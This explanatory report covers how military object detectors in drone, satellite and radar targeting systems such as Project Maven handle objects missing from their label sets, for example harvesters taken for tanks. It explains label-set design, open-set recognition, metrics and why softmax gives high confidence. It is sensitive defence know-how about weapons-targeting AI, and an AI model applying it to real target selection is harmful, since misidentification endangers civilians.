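# Closed label sets and unknown objects in military object classifiers

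## What a military object classifier can and cannot report

Military object classifiers are programs that recognise vehicles, weapons and people in images from drones, satellites and radar. Developers train them on images that people have labelled with names from a fixed list, such as tank, truck and artillery. This list, the label set, contains every answer the program can give. Battlefields contain much more than any list covers, including new and modified equipment, tractors, ambulances and people mending a roof. Anything whose category is missing from the label set is an unknown object, and the program cannot name it correctly because the correct name is not among its outputs.

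In the technical literature, a classifier assigns an image, or a cropped part of one, to a category. A detector finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each and assigns each a category. Searching video requires a detector because a single frame can contain several objects and a lot of empty ground. Most such models are built on the assumption that the data they receive in use will come from the same distribution as their training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption. A closed-set model is designed on the assumption that every object it encounters belongs to its label set.

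### Where armed forces use this software

One use is video exploitation, which means extracting information from surveillance footage. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes a detection system that processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time (*Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*). Janes, the defence publisher, dates the announcement to 10 August 2026. The training data come from 5 million annotated battlefield frames and cover tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed drones. The 70% is a share of enemy targets, so it doesn't measure how the system handles other objects, such as tractors. In the United States, an official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) says the Maven Smart System, a product of the Pentagon's Project Maven, has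 replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.

Satellite image search applies the same methods to large areas photographed from orbit. Less public detail is available about it, though CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* describes AI that analyzes satellite and drone images to assess damage. Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the military name for software that identifies targets in sensor data. One important sensor is synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from radar echoes collected along a flight path. RBC-Ukraine describes a training library for military recognition models that contains SAR data and both infrared and ordinary video.

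Recognition software also helps to steer weapons. Kakissis (2026), in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*, reports on a Ukrainian company that fits image recognition to first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through a video link. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that AI improves functions such as target recognition, tracking and the final stretch of navigation, but does not yet make whole systems autonomous. An error in that final stretch leaves little time to correct it. The Institute for the Study of War, in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then veered off at the last minute and struck a pile of debris. It is not possible to tell from the footage alone whether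 recognition, tracking or steering failed.

### What a label set looks like

Published label sets can be very short. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, trained a detector on seven labels: artillery, missile, radar, multiple rocket launcher, soldier, tank and vehicle. The benchmark in *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) has only three. Its "heavily armored" category includes tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry fighting vehicles and rocket launchers. The second category covers lightly armoured or unarmoured vehicles, and the third covers trucks. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, merged cars, buses and battle tanks into a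 single "vehicle" category, alongside "person", to test models trained on civilian images.

Whether an object counts as unknown therefore depends on the list of labels. A combine harvester fits none of the three categories in the tracking benchmark. In Liezenga and colleagues' scheme, "vehicle" would be a correct label for it, but wouldn't show whether it is a weapon. An article from DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports the same limitation in exercises, where units using AI identification tools could tell only general categories such as "tracked" or "wheeled". The tools could not identify main battle tanks, infantry fighting vehicles or a vehicle's national origin.

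### One frame through a detector

Farm machinery is a realistic example of an object that a classifier could mistake for a tank. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Russia bragged it blew up an advanced Ukrainian tank* (2023) carried an Associated Press analysis that found the supposed tank in a Russian strike video was apparently farm machinery parked in a field. The claim that it was a tank came from people, not a classifier.

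A detector that can label objects only as tanks, trucks or artillery might process a frame of drone video that shows one tank, one truck and two combine harvesters.

The software first scales the frame to the size its network accepts. Liezenga et al. and Shuvo et al. both used 640 by 640 pixels. At that size, a vehicle 30 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide frame shrinks to 10 pixels. This reduction matters even for listed objects, because all the models Liezenga et al. tested had trouble with small objects seen from the air.

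The network then proposes candidate boxes. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), a study of how detectors handle unknown objects in everyday photographs, reports that there are usually about 1,000 per image. Each box gets a score for every category in the label set. Here the categories are tank, truck and artillery, so no box gets a score for harvester.

The software then discards every box whose best score falls below a confidence threshold, so those boxes never appear on a screen. Developers usually pick the threshold that gives the best accuracy on test images of the listed categories, so unknown objects don't affect the choice. Many detectors then remove duplicates, keeping the highest-scoring box where several cover the same object. The final output is a set of boxes, each with a category name and a score.

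With invented scores and a threshold of 0.50, the frame might come out like this:

| Object in the frame | Tank score | Truck score | Artillery score | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.11 | A box marked "tank" |
| Truck | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.02 | A box marked "truck" |
| Harvester, side view | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 | A box marked "tank" |
| Harvester, from above | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.07 | No box |

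The two harvesters show that a detector can either report an unknown object under a listed name or miss it. Montoya and colleagues treat both errors as safety-critical. Changing the threshold only exchanges one error for the other. At 0.30, the detector reports the second harvester as a truck. At 0.65, it reports neither harvester, and at 0.75 it also misses the real truck.

If the classifier ignores an unknown object, its output for that area is the same as for an empty field. An analyst watching the video may still notice the object, but someone working only from the list of detections cannot. A mislabeled object is easier to catch because it has a box that someone can check against the image.

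Some systems can also output "unknown" in place of a listed category, which is called rejection. In the form that Montoya and colleagues test, the software computes a second score for each box that passes the confidence threshold, and marks the box as unknown if this score is too low. This could mark the side-view harvester as unknown, but not the harvester seen from above, because the software had already discarded its box.

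### Near and far unknowns

A detector's response to an unknown object depends partly on how closely the object resembles a category on its list. An unknown object is "near" if it looks much like a listed category and "far" if it looks little like any of them. Montoya and colleagues studied detectors trained on twenty everyday categories, including dog, horse and television. They put foxes, zebras and laptops in the near group and the remaining unlisted categories in the far group, then inspected the images by hand. They also measured the resemblance between sets of images with CLIP, a model that turns pictures into lists of numbers that software can compare.

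For a detector trained to recognize tanks, an unlisted self-propelled gun is a near unknown and a haystack is a far one. A harvester falls between them, and how near it is can depend on the angle of view. In the study's everyday photographs, detectors mislabeled near unknowns more often and missed far ones more often. The distinction therefore helps predict which error to expect, although the study contains no military images.

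### New categories and altered appearances

A detector can also fail on an object that is on its list, for instance when the object looks different from how it did in the training images. Researchers call this kind of change covariate shift, and they call the appearance of a new category semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives the example of a driving system that learned to recognise cars by day. The system faces covariate shift when it sees cars at night and semantic shift when it sees a bicycle.

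*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines the two kinds of shift in terms of probability, where X is the image and Y is its category. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(X), differs between training and use, but the probability of each category given the image, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a dog in a raincoat may look unlike the training images but still belongs to the category "dog". Under semantic shift, P(Y|X) changes, as when a classifier trained on dogs and cats is shown a fox. Wang and colleagues' formal definition of semantic shift holds P(X) fixed, while Tamang and colleagues' definition allows it to change. The looser definition fits the battlefield better, because a new kind of vehicle usually has new shapes and textures.

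The two shifts call for different responses. A detector should still report a snow-covered tank as a tank but reject a harvester. Software that reacts to anything unusual would reject both.

Whether an unfamiliar vehicle belongs to a new category depends on the label set. If the labels include "tank", a tank model that was absent from training is a listed object with an unfamiliar appearance. If the labels are individual models, such as T-62 and T-72, the same vehicle belongs to a new category.

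### Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection

Two research fields address these problems. In open-set recognition, a model must name the listed categories correctly and reject everything else as unknown. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means determining whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Yang and colleagues regard the two as generally interchangeable for classification, but they are usually tested differently. According to Wang and colleagues, OOD tests take their unfamiliar images from other datasets, while open-set tests use categories that the developers held back from training. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, notes that the unknowns in early open-set research still resembled the training data in style.

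For a detector trained on drone video, harvesters in similar footage would make an open-set test. Photographs from an unrelated collection would make an OOD test, which may be easier because the images may also differ in texture and sharpness. Wang and colleagues found signs of this in a network trained on small photographs. Categories held back from training produced nearly the same activity as familiar ones in the early layers, which respond to edges and texture, and diverged only in later layers. Some outside datasets, such as photographs of house numbers, already looked different in the early layers. Methods that did well on one kind of test still tended to do well on the other. A good OOD result is therefore an encouraging sign that a method will recognize harvesters as unknown, but the result may depend partly on differences in image style that would be absent when a harvester appears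 in the same video.

### Four measures

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a common measure of how well a score separates known objects, which should score high, from unknown ones, which should score low. It is the chance that a random known example scores higher than a random unknown one. Suppose three tanks (known) score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two harvesters (unknown) score 0.6 and 0.3. The tank scores higher in five of the six possible tank-harvester pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The curve plots the share of known objects accepted against the share of unknown objects accepted as the threshold changes.

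AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system has to use one. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is the share of unknown objects that the system accepts as known when the threshold is set to keep 95% of known objects, so lower is better. With 200 known objects, the threshold must keep 190, and if 20 out of 50 unknown objects also pass, FPR95 is 40%. The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same method. One rejection method that Montoya and colleagues tested on far unknowns had an AUROC of 0.78 and an FPR95 of 87%.

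The other two measures are based on the unknown objects present in the images. Suppose test footage contains 20 harvesters, and the detector boxes three and marks them as unknown, boxes five and calls them tanks or trucks, and draws no box around the other twelve (60%). Unknown recall is the share of unknown objects that the detector finds and marks as unknown, here 3/20, or 15%. Each of the five misnamed harvesters is an open-set error. Montoya and colleagues divide the number of these errors by the number of labelled unknown objects, here 5/20, or 25%, which allows comparison between datasets of different sizes. A closed-set detector without a rejection step has an unknown recall of zero on any footage, because it cannot output "unknown".

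For these counts, Montoya and colleagues require the area shared by the detector's box and the object's true outline box to be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover together, so a box around a nearby shed does not count as finding the harvester.

AUROC and FPR95 leave out the twelve ignored harvesters because an object without a box has no score to rank. If the rejection score placed the other eight below every known object, AUROC would be a perfect 1.0 even though the detector had missed most of the harvesters. In an older benchmark that Montoya and colleagues re-examined, a detector drew no box on up to 59% of the images in one set, and AUROC did not reflect this.

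Unknown recall and the open-set error rate reflect such failures, but only if people have labelled the unknown objects in the test images. If nobody labelled a harvester, a detector's score does not improve when it correctly marks the harvester as unknown.

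## How the categories are chosen

Whether a harvester has a label depends on decisions people make long before a detector processes any video. Staff turn what a military organisation needs to find into a list of categories, write rules for applying them, and have people mark thousands of examples in real images. Developers then train a model on the marked images and field it. Objects can be left out at each of these stages, often without anyone deciding to exclude them.

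### Project Maven's 38 classes

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to use computer vision, the automatic recognition of things in images, on drone footage. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* describes a narrow first objective, which was to automate part of the work on drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The team planned to organise the labelling of data, obtain algorithms that could detect and classify objects, and work out what computers it needed.

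Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven, said in 2017 that its immediate focus was 38 classes of objects. The US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* says these represented the kinds of things the department needed to detect, especially in the fight against ISIS. It does not list the classes. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* mentions people, cars and types of building among the objects the software identified.

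The choice of task had already narrowed the list of categories. Allen (2017), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that AI experts had advised the department to start with a narrow problem that offered plenty of data and where mistakes would not lead to deaths. Drone video suited this advice because analysts spent much of their time counting cars, people or activities on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Activities such as digging or mending a roof are harder to define as object classes than cars or people, because they unfold over many frames and can involve several objects. A list of object classes therefore covers only part of what the analysts were counting.

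A list made for one war may also fit the next one badly. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the 2026 book *Project Maven*, says that Maven's models were not adapted to tanks or snow when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that the team had to retrain them on new images. She does not say whether "tank" was missing from the list or had too few suitable examples.

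### Turning the list into labels

A learning algorithm needs many examples of each category because the same truck looks different when the altitude, angle or image resolution changes. Allen reports that by December 2017 people had labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for Maven's first training sets, and that the team hoped to have 1 million by the end of January. If 150,000 images were divided evenly among 38 classes, each class would have about 3,900, but real collections are uneven and one image can show several objects.

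Cukor described government analysts and engineers who were cleaning up the data, and a commercial labelling company that would serve both classified and unclassified networks. The Intercept (2019) reports that Google, then a Maven contractor, sent raw images to CrowdFlower in October 2017, with instructions for its online workers. Engineers improved the instructions over the following month. The workers did not know that the job was for Google or the military, so they had little reason to point out an important object that the instructions left out.

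The public dataset xView shows the process in more detail. Staff from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency helped build it from satellite images. Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018) explain in *xView* that they began with a broad set of categories and cut it to 60. They then looked up the coordinates of mines, ports, airfields and other places likely to contain the listed objects, and searched the images by hand to confirm that the objects were there. This method finds examples efficiently, but the dataset may contain few machines that work in other kinds of places.

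Each labeller took one general category, such as trucks, and marked every instance within a square kilometre, skipping objects that were less than about 20% visible. Labellers used a specific label, such as "cargo truck", when they could tell the type, and the general label "truck" otherwise. An unfamiliar truck can therefore still receive a label. An object that fits none of the 60 categories receives no box, so the finished dataset does not distinguish it from the ground around it.

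Labellers reviewed one another's work, and supervisors looked for duplicates, invalid labels and incompletely labelled images. Experts then labelled six square kilometres from each batch themselves and compared the results. A batch passed if at least 75% of its boxes matched the experts' boxes and it contained at least 95% of the objects the experts had marked. These checks tested how well the labellers applied the list of 60 categories. The experts used the same list, so their comparison could not show whether a category was missing from it.

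### Early accuracy in the field

In December 2017 intelligence analysts tried Maven's software on video from a small ScanEagle drone at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. Government Executive reports that the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time a few days into the trial, and around 80% just over a week in, after several updates. The team had trained it on thousands of hours of archived video from the Middle East, but the general in charge said the new location was different, with, for example, more scrub, fewer buildings or animals that had not appeared in some of that video.

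Manson's book gives a less favourable picture of the first deployments, in Somalia. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, reports that special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some value in it with a contractor's help. During one raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explains that the software assessed each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered, and that it was "picking up everything".

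Both accounts concern Maven's first months in the field, but they may or may not describe the same deployment. Their figures need not conflict, because "80% correct" and "more than half wrong" may measure different things. Suppose footage contains 100 listed objects, and the software boxes 80 of them correctly but also draws 100 boxes around bushes, shadows and unlisted objects. It has found 80% of the listed objects, but 100 of its 180 boxes, or 56%, are wrong. Neither account separates errors on unlisted objects from errors on listed ones, so the figures don't show how many of the errors came from the list of 38 classes.

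Cukor deliberately fielded the software early. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Manson writes that Cukor pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in active wars, arguing that this was the only way to improve them. Early use helps expose gaps in a list of categories. Allen reports that Maven's developers quickly learned from user feedback when they were on the wrong track. However, early use also means that analysts encounter the gaps during real operations.

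### Seven label sets compared

The lists below serve different purposes. MSTAR is a US collection of radar images from the 1990s that researchers still use to test target recognition. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues assembled MilCivVeh from public online sources to study attacks on military detectors (*AutoDetect*, 2025). KIIT-MiTA is the drone dataset that Shuvo and colleagues used. The Saker Scout is a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone that the country's defence ministry has approved for combat use, according to Shephard Media's *Ukraine approves artificial intelligence-enabled Saker drone for use in combat*.

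| Label set | Images | Categories | Size | Contents | Any civilian category? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2017 | Drone video | 38 | Over 150,000 images by December 2017 | Reported examples are people, cars and types of building | None reported as specifically civilian |
| MSTAR | Radar | 10 in the usual version | About 5,000 images | Tanks, other armoured vehicles, self-propelled guns, a truck, a bulldozer | The bulldozer, a type that civilians also use |
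| xView | Satellite | 60 | About 1 million objects | Cars, trucks, ships, aircraft, trains, construction machines, buildings | Yes, almost all of them |
| MilCivVeh | Public online images | 3 | 1,456 images, 2,438 objects | Civilian car, military truck, military tank | Yes, cars only |
| KIIT-MiTA | Drone | 7 | 1,700 images, over 4,100 labels | Six military categories and "vehicle" | None named as civilian |
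| Ukrainian tracking benchmark | Drone video | 3 | 18,421 frames, 58,897 boxes | Heavily armoured, lightly armoured or unarmoured, trucks | No |
| Saker Scout | Drone | 64 reported | Not reported | "Military objects" | None reported |

The Saker figure comes second-hand from an article in The Decoder that draws on New Scientist's reporting about the drone. A count of types also doesn't measure how reliably the drone tells them apart.

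xView has the most civilian categories but no weapons. The only tanks on its list are containers, such as storage tanks and railway tank cars, so a model trained on it alone would have no correct specific name for a battle tank. MilCivVeh is the only list here that explicitly sets a civilian vehicle beside military ones. A detector with those three labels has a correct answer for a family car, but still has none for a tractor, a bus or an ambulance.

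The choice of footage can narrow a list of categories further. The Ukrainian benchmark uses drone videos from Telegram, X and YouTube, selected because they showed two or more vehicles in conditions close to real combat. These videos suit a test of tracking military vehicles, but they cannot be used to measure how often a detector would mistake civilian traffic for military vehicles.

### Coarse and fine categories

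Labellers can quickly apply a coarse category such as "heavily armoured", even to a blurred image. Coarse categories also get more examples each and cover new models of familiar equipment. In its own experiments, the benchmark paper *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* goes further and uses a binary detector, which does not distinguish types of vehicle. The drawback, as with the "tracked" and "wheeled" labels in the US exercises, is a loss of detail.

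Fine categories keep more detail, but people and networks both struggle to tell them apart. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (Pritt, 2020) describes a classifier trained on xView's 60 categories plus one for background. It was right 73% of the time overall, but it recognised every helipad in the test and only 28% of utility trucks. It also confused ground graders, which level earth with a long blade, with front loaders and bulldozers 25% of the time, probably because the machines look alike.

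Some errors came from the list of categories itself. The classifier confused "passenger vehicle" with "small car" 31% of the time, which Pritt attributes mainly to ambiguous labels. In xView, "small car" is a subtype of "passenger vehicle", and labellers used the broader name when they could not be sure of the type. This helps labellers, but a classifier that must choose one answer treats the two names as mutually exclusive, so a test can count "small car" as an error even when the object is a small car.

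Merging similar categories would remove these errors, but the classifier could no longer tell those categories apart. Whether that is acceptable depends on how someone will use the output. It may not matter to an analyst counting traffic that graders and bulldozers share a label, but a "vehicle" label that covers both personnel carriers and buses could be a serious problem for someone choosing targets.

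### Why rare and new equipment drops out

Pritt counted 316,138 buildings and 210,938 small cars in the released xView data, but only 55 helicopters. A shortage like this affects testing as well as training. If developers hold back a fifth of the helicopters, they have 11 to test on, and one extra mistake lowers the measured detection rate by nine percentage points. They can leave such a category out, merge it into a broader one, or keep it without knowing how well the classifier detects it.

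Equipment that has just appeared is harder to add as a category, because there may be no images of it to label. Collecting them can be a large project. Manson describes an effort to adapt Maven's algorithms to Chinese ships for the possible defence of Taiwan, which required a huge new collection of images. An army can plan such a collection for ships it knows about, but not for a vehicle that an enemy improvises during a war.

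Automatic labelling could reduce the manual work, but it worked poorly in the Ukrainian tracking project. The team tried labels from the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose program that outlines objects in images. On drone footage, it often split the background into meaningless pieces and failed to outline small vehicles properly. The tracker performed slightly better with hand-drawn boxes, so the team used those. A newer model might do better, but someone would still have to decide which outlined objects should get a category.

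### The case for short lists

One advantage of a short list is that each class gets more labelled examples. Maven's 150,000 images would average about 3,900 per class for 38 classes, but only about 390 for 380 classes. More examples generally help a network recognise objects from different angles and in different lighting, but they don't guarantee good results. xView contains more than 1,000 pickup trucks, yet the detectors that Lam and colleagues trained scored below 1% on them in average precision, a measure that rewards finding objects without false alarms. The same detectors scored between 30% and 58% on helicopters, which are much rarer in xView. Lam and colleagues found that the best results tended to come from larger objects against uniform backgrounds.

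Short lists can also produce fewer false alarms. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 candidate boxes in each frame, and each category has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold on a box that contains only background. Three categories would produce about three false boxes per 100 frames, and 60 categories would produce about 60. The real increase would be smaller, because similar categories tend to score high on the same patches of ground. Even a smaller increase could matter to analysts like those in Somalia, who stopped using software that marked too much.

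Having fewer categories also makes testing easier. If a model detects a category 90% of the time, a test with 100 examples of it will usually give a rate within about six points of that. At 100 examples per category, three categories would need 300 examples and 60 would need 6,000. The number of pairs of categories that the model could confuse grows faster, from three to 1,770.

Pritt's results show a benefit and a less obvious drawback of a short category list. A classifier with only two categories, passenger or cargo planes and background, reached an F1 score of 96%, compared with about 93% for the same planes in the 61-category classifier. The F1 score combines missed objects and false alarms into one number. Several of the two-category classifier's remaining errors involved small aircraft, which its list left out.

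The effect of leaving out a category was clearer with excavators. Pritt first trained a classifier on excavators and background, and in the initial test more than 90% of the objects it called excavators were excavators. The background examples came from random locations, so few of them are likely to have shown similar machines. When Pritt ran the classifier across whole satellite images, the share of detections that were correct fell to 81%, and many of the false detections were ground graders. Pritt then added ground graders as a category, using only 83 examples. The share of excavator detections that were correct rose to 91%, and the share of excavators found rose from 89% to 95%.

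The arguments for short lists therefore do not justify leaving out civilian objects that resemble targets. Adding one category with few examples made the detector better at its original task. For a tank detector, the equivalent might be a category for harvesters or excavators, even if no commander has asked to find them.

Pritt suggests choosing categories automatically by looking for the pairs that a classifier confuses most often. This method could identify graders as a useful addition because xView's labellers had already marked them, but it could not identify a machine that nobody had labelled. Someone would have to find such a machine by looking through the false alarms and recognising what the detector had boxed.

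## How a detector ignores or misnames an unlisted object

Objects that fit no category on the list still appear in the training images, where they count as background. Training on images with unlabelled harvesters, for example, teaches a detector to give harvesters low scores, as it does for grass and hedges. If a harvester still gets a high score, perhaps because it looks like a tank from one side, the detector reports it under a listed name.

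### Why unlabelled objects count as background

Training adjusts a network's internal weights to reduce a penalty, the loss, which is large when the network's output disagrees with the labels. Singh, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Open-World Object Localization by Discovering Background*, write the standard loss for finding objects in an image as:

L = (1/|A|) Σ L_cls(c, c*) + (1/|A_K|) Σ L_reg(b, b*)

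The first sum runs over A, the set of all candidate boxes. For each box, c is the network's score for whether the box contains an object, and c* is the correct score according to the labels, which is 1 if the box overlaps enough with a labelled object and 0 otherwise. The second sum runs only over A_K, the boxes that match a labelled object, and compares each box's position, b, with the labelled object's position, b*.

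An unlabelled harvester never enters the second sum, so training doesn't improve the fit of a box around it. It enters the first sum, where its correct answer is 0, as for a patch of grass. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, which equals −ln(1 − c) for a box whose correct answer is 0. A score of 0.9 for the harvester gives a penalty of 2.30, while a score of 0.1 gives 0.11, so training lowers the harvester's score. The penalty for a labelled tank is −ln(c), so training raises its score.

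Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, tested how much harm unlabelled objects do. They reduced the number of labels in two collections of everyday photographs, either by deleting a share of the labels from across the images, which left some objects unlabelled, or by removing whole images and keeping the rest fully labelled. With the same number of labels, detectors trained on fewer, fully labelled images were more accurate. The deleted labels belonged to listed categories, so the experiment measured damage to the detector's main task. However, the loss treats an unlabelled object the same way whether its category is listed, like a tank, or unlisted, like a harvester.

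*Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) measures how training affects a detector's ability to find unlisted objects. Mask R-CNN, a standard detector, was trained on 20 of the 80 categories in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, then tested on how many objects from the other 60 it boxed, whatever name it gave them. Its average recall, the share of objects found averaged over increasingly strict rules for how well a box must fit, was 10.9%. A second version took its background examples mostly from inside the boxes of labelled objects, where unlabelled objects are less likely to appear. That change alone raised average recall to 18.0%.

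The paper's own method reached a recall of 30.8%. It cuts out the labelled objects and pastes them onto an enlarged patch of the same photograph, which removes most of the unlabelled objects. Training on these artificial images alone gave a recall of only 4.3%, because they look so different from real photographs. The method therefore also uses real images, but only to learn the outlines of labelled objects. This part of the training uses only the areas inside labelled boxes, so it does not penalise the network for responding to anything else.

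The same problem occurs in images taken from above. *Few-shot Object Detection in Remote Sensing* (2023) reports that unlabelled objects of new categories can be misclassified as background during training. It also cites earlier work in which the part of a detector that proposes boxes, after training on the original categories, often missed objects from new ones.

A longer list of categories seems to help a detector notice objects that are not on it. *Exploiting Unlabeled Data with Vision and Language Models for Object Detection* (2022) left some categories out of training and checked what share of their objects still received a candidate box. The share fell clearly with COCO's categories but hardly changed with those of LVIS, a dataset that labels many more kinds of object. Military lists with three or seven categories are much shorter than COCO's, so the COCO result is probably the better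 guide to detectors trained on them.

Some of this suppression is useful. Someone searching for tanks does not want boxes around harvesters, and training on images where harvesters count as background helps prevent those boxes. But the same process can suppress an unlisted rocket launcher if it appeared in the background of old training footage.

Equipment that did not exist when the images were collected never appeared in training, so the detector was never penalized for detecting it. Its score depends on whether it looks more like the listed vehicles or the background. In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, a study partly funded by the US Naval Research Laboratory, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) argue that background examples cannot prepare a detector for such objects, because a list leaves out unlimited kinds of object and a dataset can include only a few of them. They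 therefore consider it unrealistic to expect a detector to reject kinds of object absent from training.

### Where an unlisted object drops out

A detector can lose an unlisted object at several points before it displays its results. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, has two stages. The first scores each candidate box on whether it contains any object, and passes only the highest-scoring boxes to the second, which names them. Training teaches the first stage to score unlabelled objects as background, so an unlisted object such as a harvester may never reach the second. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2022) points out that a detector cannot identify an object as unknown if it never proposes the region that contains it.

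The confidence threshold then removes many of the remaining boxes. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, studied the confidence scores of a detector that had learned all 80 COCO categories. Their 890 test images contained 4,943 listed objects and 1,853 unlisted ones. They measured how far, on average, the scores in one group would have to move to match those in another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores for listed objects were 0.530 away from those for background, but the scores for unlisted objects were only 0.126 away. A threshold high enough to remove most of the background will therefore also remove many unlisted objects.

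The network contained more information about unlisted objects than its confidence scores showed. Zhang, Lu and Betz trained a small additional program on a few hundred images in which people had labelled the unlisted objects too. The program combined the confidence score with the activity in the network's last hidden layer and the size and position of the box. With this program, the distance between unlisted objects and background rose to 0.538.

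Removing duplicate boxes can also hide an unlisted object. Suppose a harvester stands partly behind a truck, and the detector draws a box labelled "truck" around each. Both boxes are 60 pixels wide and 40 high, and one is 15 pixels to the right of the other, so they share 1,800 of their combined 3,000 pixels, an overlap of 60%. If the software treats boxes with the same label and an overlap above 50% as duplicates, it keeps only the one with the higher score. If the truck's box scores 0.71 and the harvester's 0.55, the analyst sees one truck. A second real truck in the harvester's position could disappear the same way. Some newer detectors, such as RT-DETR, do not need this step.

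Rejection scoring comes after all these steps, so it cannot recover an object that no longer has a box. Montoya and colleagues suggest that the confidence threshold may be the main bottleneck. Lowering the threshold would leave more boxes to score, though many of the extra boxes would contain only background.

### How softmax hides weak evidence

An unlisted object that keeps its box gets a name from the list. The last layer of the network produces a logit, or raw score, for each category. Many classifiers turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula, in which z_k is the logit for category k and the sum runs over every category in the label set:

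p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Suppose a classifier outputs logits of 4.0 for tank, 1.0 for truck and 0.5 for artillery. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1.6, which add up to about 59. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.93, 0.05 and 0.03. If every logit were 3 lower, at 1.0, −2.0 and −2.5, the probabilities would be the same, because each exponential and the total would all be about 20 times smaller.

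Softmax therefore depends only on the differences between logits. A probability of 0.93 for "tank" means that the object fits "tank" much better than "truck" or "artillery", even if it fits "tank" poorly. A harvester could get 0.93 because it looks slightly like a tank and even less like the other two. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes softmax as discarding the absolute magnitudes of the logits.

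*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares two photographs classified by a network with 100 categories. The top softmax probability was 1.0 for the first photograph and 0.998 for the second. The network named the first correctly but ranked the correct category 27th for the second. A score calculated from the logits, without softmax's division by the total, was 32.49 for the first and 14.08 for the second. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) shows a similar pair in which the second image came from a different dataset. Some rejection scores use this gap between the logit-based scores of the two images.

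The overall level of the logits is also an imperfect measure of evidence. It tends to be higher for familiar images, but the softmax formula does not guarantee this. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so training on those probabilities does not directly correct the level.

Detectors also need a way to handle boxes that contain no listed object, and Dhamija and colleagues group detectors by how they do this. Faster R-CNN adds "background" as an extra category in the softmax. If the background logit is 2.0 in both versions of the example above, the probability of "tank" is 0.82 with the original logits. With the lower logits, it falls to 0.26, and "background" gets 0.72. At a threshold of 0.50, the detector discards the second box, so it avoids falsely reporting a tank but ignores the object.

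RetinaNet, another common detector, scores each category separately by converting its logit with the formula 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so the scores need not add up to one. In the example, the score for "tank" falls from 0.98 to 0.73 when the logits drop by 3. Separate scores preserve some information about the strength of the evidence, but 0.73 is still well above a threshold of 0.50. Early versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors, first calculate an "objectness" score, which their developers present as the probability that a box contains a listed object. Dhamija and colleagues found that this score was also high for many unlisted objects.

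None of these designs reliably prevents a detector from confidently misnaming an unlisted object. Dhamija and colleagues tested detectors trained on 20 everyday categories, which did not include elephants. In a picture of elephants, Faster R-CNN reported a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93. In another image of unlisted objects, RetinaNet reported a cow with a score of 0.77. A higher threshold would not have helped much, because real cows and horses often get similar scores.

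### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of neural network becomes more confident as its input becomes less like the training data. These networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

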